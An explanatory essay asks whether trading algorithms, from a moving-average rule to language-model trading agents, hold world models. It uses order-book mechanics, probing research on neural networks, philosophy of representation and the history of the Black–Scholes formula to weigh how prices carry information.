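# Does a trading algorithm have a model of the world, and what do current AI systems understand of reality?

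## What does a trading algorithm take in, compute and do?

A trading algorithm is a program that turns data into orders to buy or sell a financial asset, such as a share in a company. The data are mostly numbers: prices, quantities and times. People who work with these programs often describe them as if they did more than process numbers. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech for the Bank of England, Hall (2024) imagined a program trained on past prices and economic data until it had become "a simulation of the market". Whether that phrase could be literally true depends on whether the numbers inside the program represent states of the world or only numerical quantities. The answer may differ for AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can explain what a share is and which some investors now use to place orders.

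A state of the world is how things are outside the program at a given moment. It can be a physical fact, such as that a factory has burned down, or a fact about markets and firms, such as that a pension fund still has half a million shares to sell. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses as standing for it. A number in a computer's memory might stand for a share price, a temperature or nothing at all, and philosophers disagree about what determines which. They call the property of being about something intentionality. A belief that it will rain has intentionality because it is about the weather. The term has nothing to do with intending to act. A world model is, roughly, an internal representation of the states of some environment.

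### How an order becomes a trade

On a modern exchange, a central computer matches buyers with sellers. A limit order states the highest price a trader will pay or the lowest price a trader will accept. If nobody will meet that price, the order waits in the order book, the exchange's record of unfilled orders, sorted by price. The highest waiting offer to buy is the best bid, the lowest waiting offer to sell is the best ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Traders often quote the midpoint between the two, or mid-price, as the price of a share, although no order can trade at exactly that figure.

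A market order has no set price and trades at once with the orders already waiting. *DeepLOB* (Zhang, Zohren and Roberts, 2018) gives the example of a market order to buy five shares when the best ask is 20.6. The exchange's computer fills it from the cheapest offers first and, among offers at the same price, from the one that has waited longest. The order uses up every offer at the two lowest prices, so the best ask rises to 20.8. If the best bid has not moved, the spread has widened by 0.2 and the mid-price has risen by 0.1. The exchange sends out messages recording what happened, and other programs take them in and respond.

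In the 2017 London Stock Exchange data that Zhang and colleagues used, each share had about 150,000 order-book events a day, on average a fifth of a second apart. They also cite earlier work which found that more than 90% of orders are cancelled.

Many of the waiting offers belong to market makers, traders that continually quote a price to buy and a higher price to sell. A market maker that buys at 20.5 and sells at 20.6 earns the difference, called the spread. The trading firm Citadel Securities says the spread is often much less than 1% of a security's price. A market maker can lose money when a customer has better information. For example, someone who has learned of a coming takeover will buy at 20.6, and the market maker will have sold the shares too cheaply.

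Nothing in the order book distinguishes that buyer from the others. The buyer's information is a hidden state, a fact that affects the data but does not appear in them. (Engineers also use "hidden state" to mean something different, the numbers inside a neural network.) Hudson River Trading's *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Trading* (2021) contrasts markets with chess, where nearly everything a player needs is visible on the board. In a market, the identities and holdings of the other traders are hidden, and some exchanges accept orders that stay hidden until someone trades against them.

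### Five example systems

The term "trading algorithm" is used for programs with very little in common. Five examples, from a few lines of arithmetic to a general-purpose AI system, cover most of the range.

The **moving-average rule** takes in a share's closing price each day. It averages the last 5 prices and the last 20, and buys when the 5-day average exceeds the 20-day average. Suppose the share closed at 100 for fifteen days and then at 102 for five. The 5-day average is 102 and the 20-day average is 100.5, so the program sends a buy order. In the usual version, it sells when the 5-day average drops back below the 20-day average. A rule for choosing an action from what a system has observed is called a policy, and here a programmer wrote the whole policy by hand.

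The **Bayesian market maker** takes in the direction of each trade, buy or sell, and puts out two prices. It follows a textbook model named after the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom. In a stripped-down case, the share is worth either 90 or 110, and the program starts by giving each value a probability of one half. The programmer has also built in an assumption about the customers: one in five has learned the true value and trades on it, while the other four buy or sell at random. If the true value is 110, the next order is a buy with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If it is 90, only uninformed customers buy, and the probability is 0.4. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, then gives

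$$P(110 \mid \text{buy}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 0.6.$$

If a customer buys, the share's expected value is 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 90 = 102. The program calculates this before any customer arrives and sets its ask at 102, the price at which it expects to break even on a sale. It sets its bid at 98 by the same reasoning. When a customer does buy, the program takes 0.6 as its new starting probability and raises its bid to 100 and its ask to about 103.85. The spread in this model comes entirely from the chance that the customer is better informed.

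The remaining three systems contain neural networks. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units, with adjustable weights on the connections between them. Its internal activity is the set of values that the units between input and output compute for a given input. Training adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to improve a score called the training objective. The network of Zhang and colleagues takes in the last 100 states of the order book, each described by 40 prices and quantities, and outputs a forecast of up, down or no change. It was trained by supervised learning, which means that the training data include the right answer for each example. Reinforcement learning uses a numerical reward instead of right answers. The system acts, and training shifts its policy towards actions that bring more reward.

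The **profit-trained trader** is rewarded for profit. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) describes such traders, built for a simulated market fitted to data on ten US shares. Each trader takes in market signals drawn from prices and from facts about the firm, such as its profitability. It outputs the fraction of its money to put into the share, and the rest goes into a riskless asset. One network proposes the fraction and a second estimates the return it will bring. During training, the program tries variations on its proposals, collects the resulting returns and adjusts both networks. The designers supply no account of how prices form. Prices in the simulated market depend partly on "latent demand", which is demand from other investors that no published fact about the firm explains. The traders could infer this hidden state only from prices.

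*Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model* (Mohl, Bismuth and colleagues, 2026) studies the **order-message network**, which has a different objective, to predict the next message in the stream that an exchange sends out. Each message reports a new order, a cancellation or a trade. The researchers split each message into 26 tokens, small units drawn from a fixed vocabulary, and trained the network on four years of messages for eight large US companies, in windows of 500 messages. They never gave it the order book itself. As tokens arrive, the network updates a store of 65,536 numbers in each of its 13 layers, and from these it computes a probability for every possible next token. Repeating these forecasts token by token can generate an artificial stream of orders, but to trade with the network, somebody would have to add a rule for deciding which orders to place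 based on its forecasts.

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next token of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. The **language-model trader** is such a model connected to a brokerage account and news sources. Its input is text, such as a customer's instructions, headlines and prices written out as characters. Its output is also text, some of it in a fixed format that other software recognises as a request, for instance to fetch a price or buy a share. That software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that a model connected to the retail brokerage Robinhood can read the account's balances, positions and order history, and can buy and sell shares. Instructions can be simple,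 such as a request to buy 200 dollars' worth of Ford stock, an example from Roberts (2026), *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. They can also be open-ended. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes some individual investors who have agents score options contracts or look for large trades that probably come from institutions.

### Which of these are in real use

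Professional firms seldom use one program for the whole job. Hudson River Trading divides it into prediction, optimisation and execution. The first program forecasts each security's price, say five days ahead. The second uses the forecasts to choose a target portfolio, spreading the money to limit risk. The third works out how to reach the target and sends the orders. To buy 9,000 shares in five hours, it could buy 30 a minute, or it could wait for better minutes and risk having to buy faster later. Only the first program forecasts prices five days ahead, so a claim about what "the algorithm" represents may be true of one program but not another.

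*AI in Trading* (2026), by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, is the fullest recent account of professional practice. It is based on discussions with FMSB members. In its account, machine learning mostly supplies forecasts of price, volume or liquidity to a larger system, where conventional code does the trading under human supervision. Simple statistical methods are widespread. As far as FMSB understood in February 2026, generative AI, which includes language models, was not used directly for trading in wholesale markets. The paper describes market-making agents trained by reinforcement learning only in an illustrative scenario, which is not evidence that any firm runs one. In 2024, Hall similarly described networks that choose and execute their own strategies as a future possibility, not something he was seeing in the market. His understanding was that firms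 used deep learning to find signals, which they then put into simpler, more predictable programs.

Regulators' figures are harder to interpret because they probably understate how much specialist trading firms use AI. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), a survey by the European Union's markets regulator, recorded 836 uses of AI, of which 10 were in algorithmic trading and 3 in high-frequency trading. Nearly two thirds of its respondents had fewer than 50 staff, and only eight were Dutch. In France, AMF's *The Use of AI by Financial Market Participants in France* (2026) found that 1% of the uses that firms described in detail applied directly to investment services. The Dutch regulator's review, AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (April 2026), says that AI already helps to execute orders and to provide standing offers to buy and sell.

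The public evidence on the five examples is uneven. Rules like the moving-average one belong to the oldest style of algorithmic trading, which Gufler and colleagues describe as based on fixed rules. The Bayesian market maker is a theoretical model, and there is no public information on how closely commercial market makers' pricing code resembles it. Hudson River Trading says that no book or paper contains the solutions to its problems. Gufler and colleagues' profit-trained trader has traded only in simulation. Mohl and colleagues call the use of networks like theirs in real trading "uncertain".

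The language-model trader is the newest of the five and has the clearest public record of use, though among individual investors and not in the wholesale markets that FMSB covers. Robinhood (2026) reported in September that customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents since May. It also announced agents built into its own app, "coming soon" to eligible US customers, who by default must approve each trade. Robinhood says agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" on the platform that often, but a single use may only be a check of an account balance.

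## What would count as having a model of the world?

The Scottish psychologist Craik (1943) suggested in *The Nature of Explanation* that people think using a "small-scale model" of reality. He divided the process into three steps, which an engineer can follow to work out whether a bridge will bear a train before it is built. The engineer translates the bridge into symbols, such as numbers for loads and lengths, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into a fact about the bridge. An animal or person with such a model of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head and react to dangers before they arrived.

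Craik thought that machines could also model the world. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers. It looks nothing like the sea, but it adds together oscillations of different frequencies, and their sum rises and falls as the tide does. Craik defined a model as any physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the time. A computer program could easily satisfy this definition, but Craik gave no test for how much similarity is enough.

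Early AI researchers took up the idea, and some later rejected it. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on internal models by the late 1980s, asserting that "the world is its own best model". The term "world model" is now popular again, with several meanings.

### Theories, states and transitions

In finance, "model" often means the designer's theory. An option to buy gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a later date. The best-known formula for pricing one, the Black–Scholes formula, comes from a theory in which share prices move randomly with constant volatility, the typical size of their movements. A program can evaluate the formula with a few lines of arithmetic from five numbers: the share price, the fixed price, the time remaining, the interest rate and the volatility. It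 doesn't have to simulate the price's movements. The people who chose the formula have a model of the share price, but that doesn't show that the program has one.

A representation of the present state, by contrast, is part of the running system. The Bayesian market maker stores a probability that the share is worth 110 and updates it as customers buy and sell. This probability could count as a representation of the share's true value.

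A transition model gives the probability of each next state for each present state and action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses the standard notation, which in simplified form is

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. In the same notation, a policy is $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, the probability of each action given the history $h_t$ so far. A system can have a policy without a transition model. The moving-average rule goes straight from prices to orders, and nothing in it estimates what an order will do to the price.

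AI researchers disagree about which of these things deserve the name "world model". *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, found no universally accepted definition. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a computer-vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its images look, while a reinforcement-learning researcher judges it by whether it improves performance at a task. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a narrow reading from a broad one. The narrow reading requires a world model to predict what would happen if an agent took particular actions, so it has to include a transition model. The broad reading covers anything that predicts or generates future states of the world, including a video generator that takes no actions as input. Zhu's definition is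 broader still, because it also includes a learned representation of the present state alone. Kori and Russo set a more demanding standard in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), arguing that a useful world model should capture the things in an environment, their properties and how they interact.

The narrow reading matters in trading because a forecast that is right for an observer can be wrong for someone who acts on it. Suppose prices tend to rise after large purchases because many large buyers have good information. A program could learn this pattern from past orders and correctly forecast a rise whenever somebody else buys heavily. But if the program places a large order with no information behind it, the price may rise briefly and fall back. Yu and colleagues express this difference with the operator $do$. They write $P(o \mid a)$ for the probability of an observation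 $o$ given that an action $a$ occurred in the data, and $P(o \mid do(a))$ for its probability when someone sets the action from outside. A transition model for trading has to supply the second probability.

Another way to compare models is by the questions they can answer. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* explains a ranking proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, using the solar system as an example. A lookup table stores answers to a fixed set of questions. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows how their positions change. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would differ if the Sun were 5% heavier. The equivalent question in a market might be what a share would cost today if a pension fund had not sold last week.

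### A definition that researchers can test

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the most useful definition for examining a trading program. The definition covers only representations of the present state, and the paper leaves the effects of actions to later work. One of the paper's examples is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found a single unit in it whose value tracked whether the review was favourable. The table applies the definition's five main parts to this network and to the moving-average rule.

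| Symbol | Meaning | Review network | Moving-average rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W$ | The world | Reviewers and their opinions | The market for the share |
| $X$ | The input data | The text of the reviews | The last 20 closing prices |
| $Z$ | The internal activity | The values of the network's units | The difference between the two averages |
| $Y$ | The output | A forecast of the next character | An order to buy or sell |
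| $M$ | A simplified picture of the world | Whether the reviewer was pleased | The share's "trend" |

Some process of observation, $\alpha$, turns the world into data. Here, people write reviews and Amazon collects them. The first part of the network's calculation, $f_1$, turns the data into internal activity. A map $g$ then reads the simplified picture from that activity. There is also a direct route from the world to the picture, $\varphi$, which for the reviews is a person's judgement of whether the writer was pleased. The network contains a world model if the two routes agree:

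$$\varphi(w) = g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)$$

for the relevant states $w$ of the world. Real networks make mistakes, so in practice a good approximation is enough.

Both $\varphi$ and $g$ must be simple. Otherwise, $g$ could do all the modelling itself. For example, someone could attach a weather-forecasting program to a list of thermometer readings and claim that the list contained tomorrow's weather. Researchers therefore usually require $g$ to be linear, meaning it multiplies each internal number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For the review network, $g$ only has to pick out one unit. Simplicity is harder to define for $\varphi$, because nobody can write down the whole world mathematically. Li and colleagues suggest accepting any description that a person can reasonably understand.

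The definition is about how a system works inside, so a system can get good results without meeting it. Li and colleagues imagine a program that predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a complete table. It would never be wrong, but they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same board have separate entries, and nothing in the program records that the boards are the same. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) draws a similar lesson for economists from AI research, that accurate prediction alone does not show that a system has learned the right underlying structure. Many people take the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 to show that success at a task requires a model, but whether success requires a model is a separate question from what a model is.

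### Learned, emergent and causal

To find a suitable map $g$, researchers fit a probe. They run the network on many inputs for which they already know the quantity of interest and record its internal activity. They then fit a simple function that predicts the quantity from the activity, and test it on inputs they held back. The usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the quantity that the probe accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than giving the average answer every time.

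A high score may reflect the data more than the network. Li and colleagues call a world model **learned** only if no equally simple function can read $M$ directly from the input $X$. They point out that a table of which words occur near each other already contains, in roughly linear form, relations such as the one between a country and its capital. If a network is given such a table as input, finding those relations inside the network is no evidence that it learned them.

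Takens's theorem applies to systems that change by a fixed, smooth rule. If $n$ numbers describe the full state of such a system and an observer records only one number at each step, then under mild conditions a window of $2n + 1$ successive readings contains a smoothly distorted copy of the whole state. A swinging pendulum, for example, has a state of two numbers, its angle and its speed. One reading of the angle does not give the speed, but if the angle goes from 10 to 12 degrees in a tenth of a second, the pendulum is moving at about 20 degrees a second. A researcher who finds the speed inside a network that takes in windows of angles may therefore credit training with something that was already in the input. Markets do not follow a fixed rule of this kind, since new orders arrive for reasons outside the price record, but the same caution applies to any network that takes in a window of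 past prices.

Researchers can also probe a second network with the same design but random weights. If the probe does equally well there, training did not produce the representation. Mohl and colleagues used an untrained network in this way as a control for the order-message network.

A world model is **emergent**, in the sense that Li and colleagues give the word, if no equally simple function can read $M$ from the output $Y$. If engineers train a network to label reviews as favourable or unfavourable, something inside it will almost inevitably correspond to "favourable", because the task requires it. Radford's network only had to predict characters, which makes its sentiment unit more interesting. (Other AI researchers use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a different idea.)

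Even a learned and emergent world model might not affect the output. For example, half of a network's internal numbers might track the weather while only the other half affect the output. A probe would detect the information about the weather, but erasing it wouldn't change the output. A world model is **causal** if $M$ makes a predictable difference to some aspect of the output. Radford's team tested this by fixing the sentiment unit at 0 or 1 while the network generated text. The network produced unfavourable reviews when the unit was set to 0 and favourable ones when it was set to 1. Li and colleagues add that a later paper questioned the unit's role in prediction, with unclear results.

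When the information is spread over many units, researchers use steering, which changes the activity along a chosen direction. They can find a direction by taking the average activity when the quantity is high and subtracting the average when it is low. They then add a multiple of this difference to the network's activity and check whether the output changes as it should if the direction represents that quantity. They also need to try changes of the same size in other directions, because almost any large disturbance will alter the output somehow. Researchers have applied probes and steering to networks trained on moves in the board game Othello and, more recently, on market data.

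### Testing the moving-average rule

The moving-average rule is simple enough to test by hand. Let $p_1$ be the latest closing price, $p_2$ the one before it, and so on back to $p_{20}$. The program subtracts the 20-day average from the 5-day average to get a number that traders would call the trend:

$$T = \frac{p_1 + \dots + p_5}{5} - \frac{p_1 + \dots + p_{20}}{20} = 0.15\,(p_1 + \dots + p_5) - 0.05\,(p_6 + \dots + p_{20}).$$

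For the share that closed at 100 for fifteen days and then at 102 for five, $T$ is 0.15 × 510 − 0.05 × 1,500 = 1.5. *Which Trend Is Your Friend?* (Levine and Heje Pedersen, 2016) shows that any such rule is also a weighted sum of past price changes. Here the weights rise from 0.15 on the latest daily change to 0.75 on the fifth latest, and then fall by 0.05 a day. The share's fifth latest change was a rise of 2 and its other changes were zero, so $T$ is again 0.75 × 2 = 1.5.

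The trend is therefore not learned in Li and colleagues' sense, because a linear function can compute it directly from the input. This holds even if $T$ stands for something deeper, such as investors' slow reaction to good news. Since $T$ is a weighted sum of the twenty prices, a linear function can compute from the prices anything that a linear probe can read from $T$.

The trend is barely emergent either, because a buy order shows that $T$ is above zero and a sell order shows that it is below. This output fully determines the simplified picture $M$ if $M$ is just "up" or "down", but shows only the sign if $M$ is the size of the trend.

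The rule does meet the causal condition. If someone overwrote the stored 1.5 with −1.5, the program would sell instead of buying. Li and colleagues would call $T$ causally complete, because it determines the whole output. They do not expect anyone to find this strong property in a system such as ChatGPT, but it is easy to achieve in a program whose output depends on only one internal number.

Volatility, by contrast, cannot be measured by a weighted sum of returns (percentage changes in price over some period). Returns of +2% and −2% average to zero, and so do returns of +0.1% and −0.1%, although the price moves twenty times as far in the first case. More generally, reversing the sign of every return reverses the sign of any weighted sum but leaves volatility unchanged. A program has to do something nonlinear first, such as squaring the returns.

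Huang and Wang (2026), in *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility*, simulated a market of six assets in which volatility was a hidden state that only the researchers knew. They trained small neural networks to forecast each asset's next squared return from its previous 21 returns. In runs where volatility followed a year-long cycle, a linear probe could not recover volatility from a linear transformation of the returns ($R^2$ of about 0). After the network had also rescaled the transformed numbers, a nonlinear step, the probe's $R^2$ was 0.89. Removing this signal made the forecasts worse. The representation was therefore learned and causal, but not clearly emergent, because the network's output was a forecast of variance, which is volatility squared.

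These results depend on which functions count as simple. Without training anything, a programmer could write a few lines of code that average the squares of the last 20 returns. That average would meet the "learned" condition if only linear functions count as simple, but not if squares count too.

The Bayesian market maker is a harder case. Each purchase multiplies the odds that the share is worth 110 by 1.5, and each sale divides them by 1.5. The logarithm of the odds is therefore a linear function of the input: a constant times the number of purchases minus the number of sales. One can also calculate the probability from the program's ask price. On this logarithmic scale, the market maker fails the "learned" and "emergent" conditions much as the moving-average rule does, even though its programmer designed the number to track a hidden fact about the share. Li and colleagues introduced these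 conditions to exclude world models that follow trivially from the data or the task. Because the market maker fails them, finding the number inside the program is unsurprising, but the number may still represent something.

### Actions, understanding and meaning

A system could meet all of these conditions and still have no idea, in the form of a transition model, of what its actions would do. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give a precise standard for the stronger kind of model. Let $r(s)$ be the system's representation of state $s$, let $f$ be the way the environment really changes, and let $\hat f$ be the system's internal prediction. They call the model faithful if different states always have different representations and if

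$$\hat f\big(r(s), a\big) = r\big(f(s, a)\big)$$

for every state $s$ and action $a$. In words, predicting the next state internally must give the same result as letting the environment change and then representing its new state.

They showed the gap with a standard control problem, in which a cart has to swing a pole upright by moving left and right. They gave a planning program the exact state of the cart and pole but added noise to its predictions of the next state. The program's reward fell as its predictions got worse, but probes could not detect the fault because they still recovered the present state perfectly.

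Good performance can hide such a fault too. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three kinds of AI system that learn world models, called DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on three deliberately simple control tasks. None learned a faithful model. When the systems worked from images, their predictions for the cart and pole diverged from what happened within 0.6 seconds of simulated time. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their predictions went wrong within a few steps, possibly because the networks that choose actions compensate for the errors. Three small tasks cannot establish how common this is, but they show that high rewards do not prove that a system has an accurate transition model, and the same is true of a trading program's high profits.

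Li and colleagues also deliberately leave understanding out of their definition. They think that asking whether a network "understands" its input mostly causes confusion, while asking whether it contains a world model leads to questions that experiments can answer. *Beyond World Models* (2025) agrees that the two questions differ, and argues from case studies in the philosophy of science that a system could have representations like a world model and still lack human-level understanding.

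The definition also does not determine what an internal number is about. A researcher chooses the map $\varphi$, and that choice fixes the label on $M$. If someone gave the moving-average program twenty daily temperatures instead of twenty prices, it would do the same arithmetic, and a researcher could choose a different $\varphi$ that labels the result a warming trend instead of the share's trend. Li and colleagues' conditions can show that a number matches some fact about a share and affects the program's orders, but not whether that is enough to make the number about the share.

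## Are prices and orders only numbers, or are they states of the world?

There is a simple argument that no number inside a trading program could be about a share, however well the two match:

1. A trading program takes in only numbers.
2. A system that takes in only numbers can represent only numbers.
3. Therefore a trading program represents nothing in the world outside it.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to find a false premise. The premise about inputs is hard to fault, because even the language-model trader, whose input is text, runs on software that converts each token into numbers before the network processes it. If the argument is sound, it counts against ChatGPT and Claude as well as the moving-average rule.

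The claim that a system fed only numbers can represent only numbers is much weaker. A digital colour photograph is also a list of numbers, which give the brightness of red, green and blue light at each point. Engineers can train a neural network on such lists to tell cats from dogs in new photographs. Halpern (2023) points out in *Financializing Intelligence* that nobody has to explain to the network what a cat is. Yet it is hard to explain why its answers are so often right without mentioning cats. The animals reflected the light that determined the numbers, and the network's output depends on patterns that cats produce and dogs don't.

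The argument's reasoning applies to people too, even if a defender insists that the network doesn't represent cats because people supplied the label. The eye and ear send the brain electrical pulses, and a neuroscientist could write these down as a list of times without leaving out anything the brain receives. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) discusses the philosopher Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a brain in a vat. A computer reads the brain's outgoing signals and feeds it plausible sensory signals in return, and the brain may be unable to tell that anything is wrong. Ordinary brains also deal with the world only through their inputs and outputs. People can still think about cats, so a system that receives only signals can represent more than signals.

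Representation may require something that brains have and programs lack, such as a body or an evolutionary history. Theories of what gives an internal state its content disagree about this. If representation does require such a thing, the program fails to represent the world because it lacks that thing, not because its inputs are numbers.

The premise that a system can represent only the kind of thing it takes in would also imply that a trading program doesn't represent numbers. A computer's memory physically holds electric charges, which people interpret as numbers.

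### Is a price a fact about the world?

The numbers in a photograph of a cat record light that came from the cat. It is less clear what a price records. A thermometer reading of 20.6 reports a temperature that would have been the same without the thermometer, but a share has no market price until people trade it. Healy (2006) observes in *MacKenzie's Engine* that an exchange is not like Halley's Comet, which would carry on as before whatever people did.

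Things that depend on people can still be real, though. The philosopher John Searle distinguishes brute facts, such as the existence of the Earth, from institutional facts, such as the existence of Utah, which depend on human institutions. Institutional facts, in his formula, have the form "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of printed paper (X) counts as a dollar bill (Y) in an American bank (C), and people can pay with it only because they collectively accept it as one. Searle says in *What is an Institution?* that economics is largely about such facts. On this view, it is a fact about the world that a share last traded at 20.6, and a person who thinks it traded at 25 is wrong. In *What is Money?*, Smit, Buekens and du Plessis reject Searle's theory in favour of one closer to standard economics, but they don't deny that there are facts about money and property.

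In *The Construction of Social Reality* (Smith and Searle, 2003), an exchange about Searle's book of the same name, the philosopher Barry Smith objected that a blip on a bank's computer disk is not money. Nobody can buy anything with the blip, which only records that a customer has money. Searle conceded the point. In *Searle and de Soto*, Smith similarly says that a written record of the moves in a chess game is not part of the game. If an order book is like that record, a program that takes in the book receives a description of the market rather than the market itself.

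An exchange's own order book is in some ways more like a chessboard than a score sheet, because it is part of the market itself. If chess players lose their score sheet, the pieces stay where they are, but if the exchange's computer deletes an offer to sell at 20.6, nobody can trade against that offer. The queue in the computer also determines which of two offers at the same price will trade first. The copy that a trading firm builds from the exchange's messages is like a score sheet. It can be late or wrong, and correcting it changes nothing at the exchange.

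The order book is still only part of the market. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, write the full state of an economy at time $t$ as

$$s_t = \big(x_t,\ \{z_t^i\},\ \{b_t^i\},\ \mathcal{I}_t\big).$$

Here $x_t$ covers economy-wide conditions such as prices, volatility and public news, $z_t^i$ is what participant $i$ owns and owes, $b_t^i$ is what that participant believes, and $\mathcal{I}_t$ is the rules under which everyone acts. Most trading programs receive a small part of $x_t$ and must infer or ignore the rest.

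Even if a price is a fact about the world, a program that takes in prices may not represent them as prices. Suppose a share closes at 100 for nineteen days, and the company then splits each share into two. The share closes at 50 on the twentieth day, and each investor has twice as many shares with the same total value. The moving-average rule's 5-day average drops to 90 and its 20-day average to 97.5, so it sends a sell order. (Data suppliers usually adjust the old prices to prevent this.) "Only numbers" is a fair description of how this program treats prices, because it averages and compares them without allowing for a change in what one share is. A different program could take in the same prices, along with a notice of the split, and correct for it.

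### Models that change the prices they describe

Prices also differ from thermometer readings in that a new theory of prices can change the prices themselves. In *An Equation and Its Worlds* (2003), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie recounts a well-documented case, the history of the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes first tested their formula on a New York broker's records and found only an approximate fit. The fit was initially worse on the options exchange that opened in Chicago in 1973, but by the second half of the 1970s, the differences between the formula's prices and market prices there had become too small to matter economically.

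This was partly because traders were using the formula. Black sold sheets of theoretical prices, and market makers used them to look for pairs of options on the same share where one was expensive relative to the other. They sold the expensive one and bought the cheap one. Selling tends to lower a price and buying to raise it, so these trades moved both prices towards those given by the formula. The theory even helped to make one of its own assumptions true. It assumes that traders can buy shares entirely with borrowed money, which US rules prohibited. Options market makers gained permission to do so, as long as their shareholdings stayed close to the amount that the theory prescribed for limiting risk.

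MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, calls economics "performative" when it is part of the economic processes it describes. In the strongest case, using a theory makes the world more like the theory. Using a theory can also make the world less like it, which he calls counterperformativity. Healy warns that a weaker version of the idea, that people produce markets by acting, is trivial. The interesting claim is that a particular model changed a particular set of prices.

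After the crash of 19 October 1987, option prices moved away from the formula again. MacKenzie uses this to answer the possible objection that the formula had been right all along and traders had gradually learned the correct prices. If the formula gave the correct prices, it would be odd for traders to abandon them. The formula assumes that share prices follow a lognormal random walk, in which very large sudden moves are extremely rare. On that assumption, the fall in futures on the S&P 500 share index on the day of the crash had a probability of about $10^{-160}$.

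It is harder to say how much of the earlier fit came from traders using the formula, because new technology was also reducing trading costs and making the theory's assumptions more realistic. In *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), MacKenzie and Millo attribute the theory's success both to traders' use of it and to changes in the markets. MacKenzie accepts that such before-and-after comparisons cannot prove that the model caused the change.

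A model can change prices only within limits. MacKenzie imagines that Black and Scholes had made an algebraic mistake and published a formula that gave twice the correct value for an option. The formula would not have lasted, because buyers who relied on it would have kept losing money, and other traders could have made nearly riskless profits by selling them options. Financial models can represent the world as well as make it, though Halpern takes the history to mean that they make it instead of representing it. To find that prices had moved towards the formula, MacKenzie had to treat it as a description that can be more or less accurate.

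Performativity therefore does not justify the "only numbers" argument, but it does show a limit of the comparison with photographs. Classifying a picture of a cat does not change the cat, whereas a trading program's orders can move the price it predicts, as can the orders of other firms that run similar programs. To represent the state of the market fully, a program would have to include itself and those similar programs.

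### How prices and orders carry information about firms

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) is the classic account of how a price can reflect events far from the market and let people respond to facts that only a few of them know. In the economist Friedrich Hayek's example, someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears. The price rises in either case, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin. Hayek thought it "very significant" that they don't need to know which of the two events happened.

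The same mechanism works for shares. If analysts learn that a company's sales are collapsing, they sell its shares, and the price falls before the company publishes its results. The price is then some evidence about the sales, but it cannot be perfect evidence. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) explained why in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. Research costs money, and if prices revealed everything that informed traders had learned, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who just looked at the price. Nobody would then pay for research, and there would be nothing for prices to reveal. In their model, prices therefore reflect the informed traders' knowledge only partially, which leaves those traders a return on what they spend.

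The Bayesian market maker, which follows the model of Glosten and Milgrom, shows how a program can extract this kind of information from orders. Suppose this time that the share is equally likely to be worth 100 or 110, and that 40% of customers know which, and the rest buy or sell at random. The same calculation as before gives a 0.7 probability that the next customer buys if the share is worth 110, and 0.3 if it is worth 100. The program therefore offers to sell at 107 and to buy at 103.

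If the first two customers both buy, the probability of the higher value becomes

$$P(110 \mid \text{two buys}) = \frac{0.7^2 \times 0.5}{0.7^2 \times 0.5 + 0.3^2 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.49}{0.58} \approx 84.5\%.$$

The program then bids 107 and asks about 109.27.

The program has received only "buy, buy". These data don't include the share's value, but the program's estimate tracks it. If the share is worth 110, on average 14 of the first 20 customers will buy. After 14 purchases and 6 sales, the program gives the higher value a probability of 99.9%. The estimate can be wrong for a while, since two purchases in a row also happen 9% of the time when the share is worth only 100. It also relies on the programmer's assumption about the customers. If none of them knew anything about the share's value, the program would still give the higher value a probability of 84.5% after two random purchases,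 but its estimate would no longer track the real value.

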